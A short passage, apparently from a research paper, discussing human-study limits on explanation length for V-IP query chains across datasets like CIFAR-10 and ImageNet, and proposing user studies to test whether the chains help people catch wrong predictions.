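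In the human studies by Ramaswamy and colleagues, explanations became much less useful beyond 32 concepts. The average chains for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the birds are shorter than this, those for Places365 are almost exactly this long, and those for ImageNet and HuffPost are much longer. The same limit may not apply to chains, because they are read in order and show the posterior at each step, but nobody has measured a limit for them.

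Kim and colleagues argue that the real test of an explanation is whether it helps someone with a task, such as debugging a model faster. For V-IP, researchers could show people photographs with the model's predictions, add the chain for half of them, and count how many wrong predictions people catch in each group. They could also give people the chain without the prediction and ask which label the model will choose. The answer "lives near water: no" is obviously wrong for a photograph of a shark, but we don't know how many people would notice it if it were one of fifty lines.
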